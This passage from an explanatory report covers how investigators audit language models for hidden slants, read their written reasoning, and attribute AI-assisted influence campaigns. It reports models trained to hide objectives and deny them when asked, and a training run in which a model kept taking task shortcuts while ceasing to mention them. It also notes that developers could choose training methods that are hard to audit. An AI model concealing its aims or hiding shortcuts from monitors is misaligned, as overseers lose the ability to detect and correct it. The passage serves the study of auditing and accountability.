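If the source seems to be training or the model's own goals, investigators can question the model to find out what it favours. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a set of practice cases for such audits. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country, and not to confess when asked directly. They then had an automated investigator examine the models with various tools.

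The most effective auditing tools used other models to write varied prompts for the model being audited. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model. Models that had learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations, and stronger training against disclosing the behaviour made audits harder. A developer who wanted to hide an objective could choose the training methods that are hardest to audit, so an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective.

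*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked whether 13 practice models from AuditBench behaved as documented before testing a new detection method on them. To pass, a model had to show the documented behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed. So when an auditor misses a documented behaviour, the model may not show it very often.

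A strict pass mark keeps experiments clean, but it may exclude the models most relevant to slow manipulation. Velez and colleagues built an assistant and wrote its instruction themselves, yet it brought up a basic income in fewer than a third of the conversations they replayed to it.

Finding a hidden slant also does not reveal its cause. The researchers trained one of the 13 models to subtly favour Russian geopolitical interests when it analyses policy, so in this case they know the cause. If an auditor found the same slant in a commercial model, the cause might be deliberate training, propaganda in the web text it learned from, or raters who happened to prefer such answers. The auditor could reliably distinguish between these only with the developer's training records.

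### What a model's written reasoning can reveal

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and investigators can search this text for signs of a plan. *CoT Monitoring* reports that a frontier model often wrote out its plan to cheat on a task, and that a second model was very effective at catching this by reading the reasoning. The paper leaves open whether the text captures everything that matters in how a model reaches its answer.

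A model can also stop writing about something it continues to do. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to these shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent during training, while signs of the shortcuts themselves became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

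In a comparable run where the model's reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the mentions stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's conclusion that the pressure on the reasoning caused the fall. The experiment concerned shortcuts on tasks, not attempts to influence people, but a developer who penalised a model for writing about manipulation might get the same result.

Written reasoning is therefore more useful for confirming a suspicion than for dismissing one. If a model writes that its instructions require it to favour a basic income, investigators have strong reason to examine the prompt. If it writes nothing like this, it may be hiding a plan, or the slant may be a habit that needs no planning. A model that learned to list one side's sources first, for example, would have no reason to mention it.

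### Who directed it?

Investigators of covert influence campaigns usually trace the accounts to the people who use them, then to an organisation and finally to its sponsor. The evidence tends to get thinner at each step. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian campaign and is unusually informative because the operators had used ChatGPT for office work as well as propaganda.

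OpenAI called the Russian campaign "Dark Clark", after Mia Clark, the invented head of a research centre that published articles about Latin America. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (2026), the operators had used ChatGPT to write reports that discussed wages, hiring and dismissals at the centre. OpenAI inferred from this that they probably controlled the centre rather than merely working there or observing it. The centre's researchers in Latin America apparently did not know this, and Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, quotes OpenAI's view that they had worked "in good faith". The researchers were therefore not responsible for the campaign's purpose, although they produced most of its visible output.

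OpenAI did not name a Russian agency. The operators had asked ChatGPT about Politology, a successor to the Wagner mercenary group, far more often than about any other Russian organisation. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, adds that the operators took credit for stunts that others had linked to Politology, such as a false story that Argentina's president had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. OpenAI still could not determine whether the same organisation ran both operations. Its caution was reasonable, because the operators' reports also claimed credit for events that had happened without them, and they may have done the same with Politology's work.

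Lautman also describes leaked documents, published by journalists in February, according to which Russia's foreign intelligence service had taken over Politology. The conclusion that the service ran Dark Clark would still depend on several uncertain claims. Suppose an investigator is 95 per cent sure that the operators were Russian, 50 per cent sure that they belonged to Politology at the time, and 80 per cent sure that the service controls Politology. The probability that all three are true is 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 38 per cent. These percentages are invented, but they show why investigators can confidently attribute an operation to a country without attributing it to a particular agency.

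The Iranian operators used at least seven fake journalists to place almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. OpenAI thought the activity resembled a commercial firm running a campaign for hire, but did not name one. If that is right, identifying the firm would still leave its client unknown.

OpenAI usually expresses its confidence in words. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) called some operations "likely" Chinese in origin, described spam as "apparently" from the Philippines, and called other attempts "potentially linked" with Russia and Iran. Readers can tell from the wording which claims are firmer, but two readers may attach quite different odds to "likely".

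OpenAI rates a campaign's impact separately from its origin, on a six-point scale of how far the material spread. It rated the Russian campaign 5 and the Iranian one 4, while most campaigns score 1 or 2. The Russian rating was high partly because governments had felt obliged to respond. Bolivia's government, for example, denied the claim, made in a fake recording, that it was about to cut off the water supply to La Paz. OpenAI also checked the operators' claims of success for itself, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). But a denial shows only that officials took the story seriously, and even a rating of 5 does not establish whether anyone believed it.

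OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that operators may use several companies' models at different stages of a campaign. This leaves a further gap in the method, because each company sees only part of the campaign.

When OpenAI investigated its customers, it had their accounts and conversations. If the suspect is the company that runs the assistant, that company holds the evidence, as xAI did. An outside investigator would need logs of who edited the prompt, messages explaining the change, and records of any payment for it. Pierre-Charles Pathé was convicted on similar evidence of money and contacts, and his articles alone would not have been enough.

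### When nobody intended the effect

AI's influence on podcasters' use of "delve" seems to have been unintended, and Yakura and colleagues call this kind of influence incidental. Even when nobody intended an effect, investigators can ask who could have known about it and who could have changed it. OpenAI had some control over the effect on "delve", since its later models removed the word when they edited text and came to use it less than people do.

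If responsibility rests on knowledge and control, it can change over time. Before anyone has reason to suspect a slant in the system, a developer is at fault only if it failed to run reasonable tests. Once an audit or a complaint has revealed the slant, a developer that leaves it in place has chosen to do so. Dated records of tests and warnings then matter more than evidence of anyone's original aims. This standard needs a duty to test, because otherwise a company could avoid responsibility by not testing.

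Several parties may also share control. Suppose a bank builds a savings assistant on another company's model, and training has biased that model toward risky funds. The bank did not create the bias and cannot retrain the model, but it can test its own product, add an instruction that corrects the bias, or choose a different model. The developer can retrain the model but may not know how the bank uses it. Each is responsible for what it could have found and fixed. Similarly, if an employee secretly adds an instruction to a prompt, the employee is responsible for the instruction, and the company is responsible for allowing unreviewed changes to the prompt.

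The hardest case would be a mild slant that many assistants share because their developers trained them on similar text. A person who uses three of them could not trace an opinion to any one, and each company could truthfully say that its own product made little difference. Staggering releases to compare users with non-users would not help much, because people still waiting for one slanted assistant would already be using another. Regulators could still require every developer to measure and disclose the slant, because that does not depend on proving which assistant changed a person's mind.
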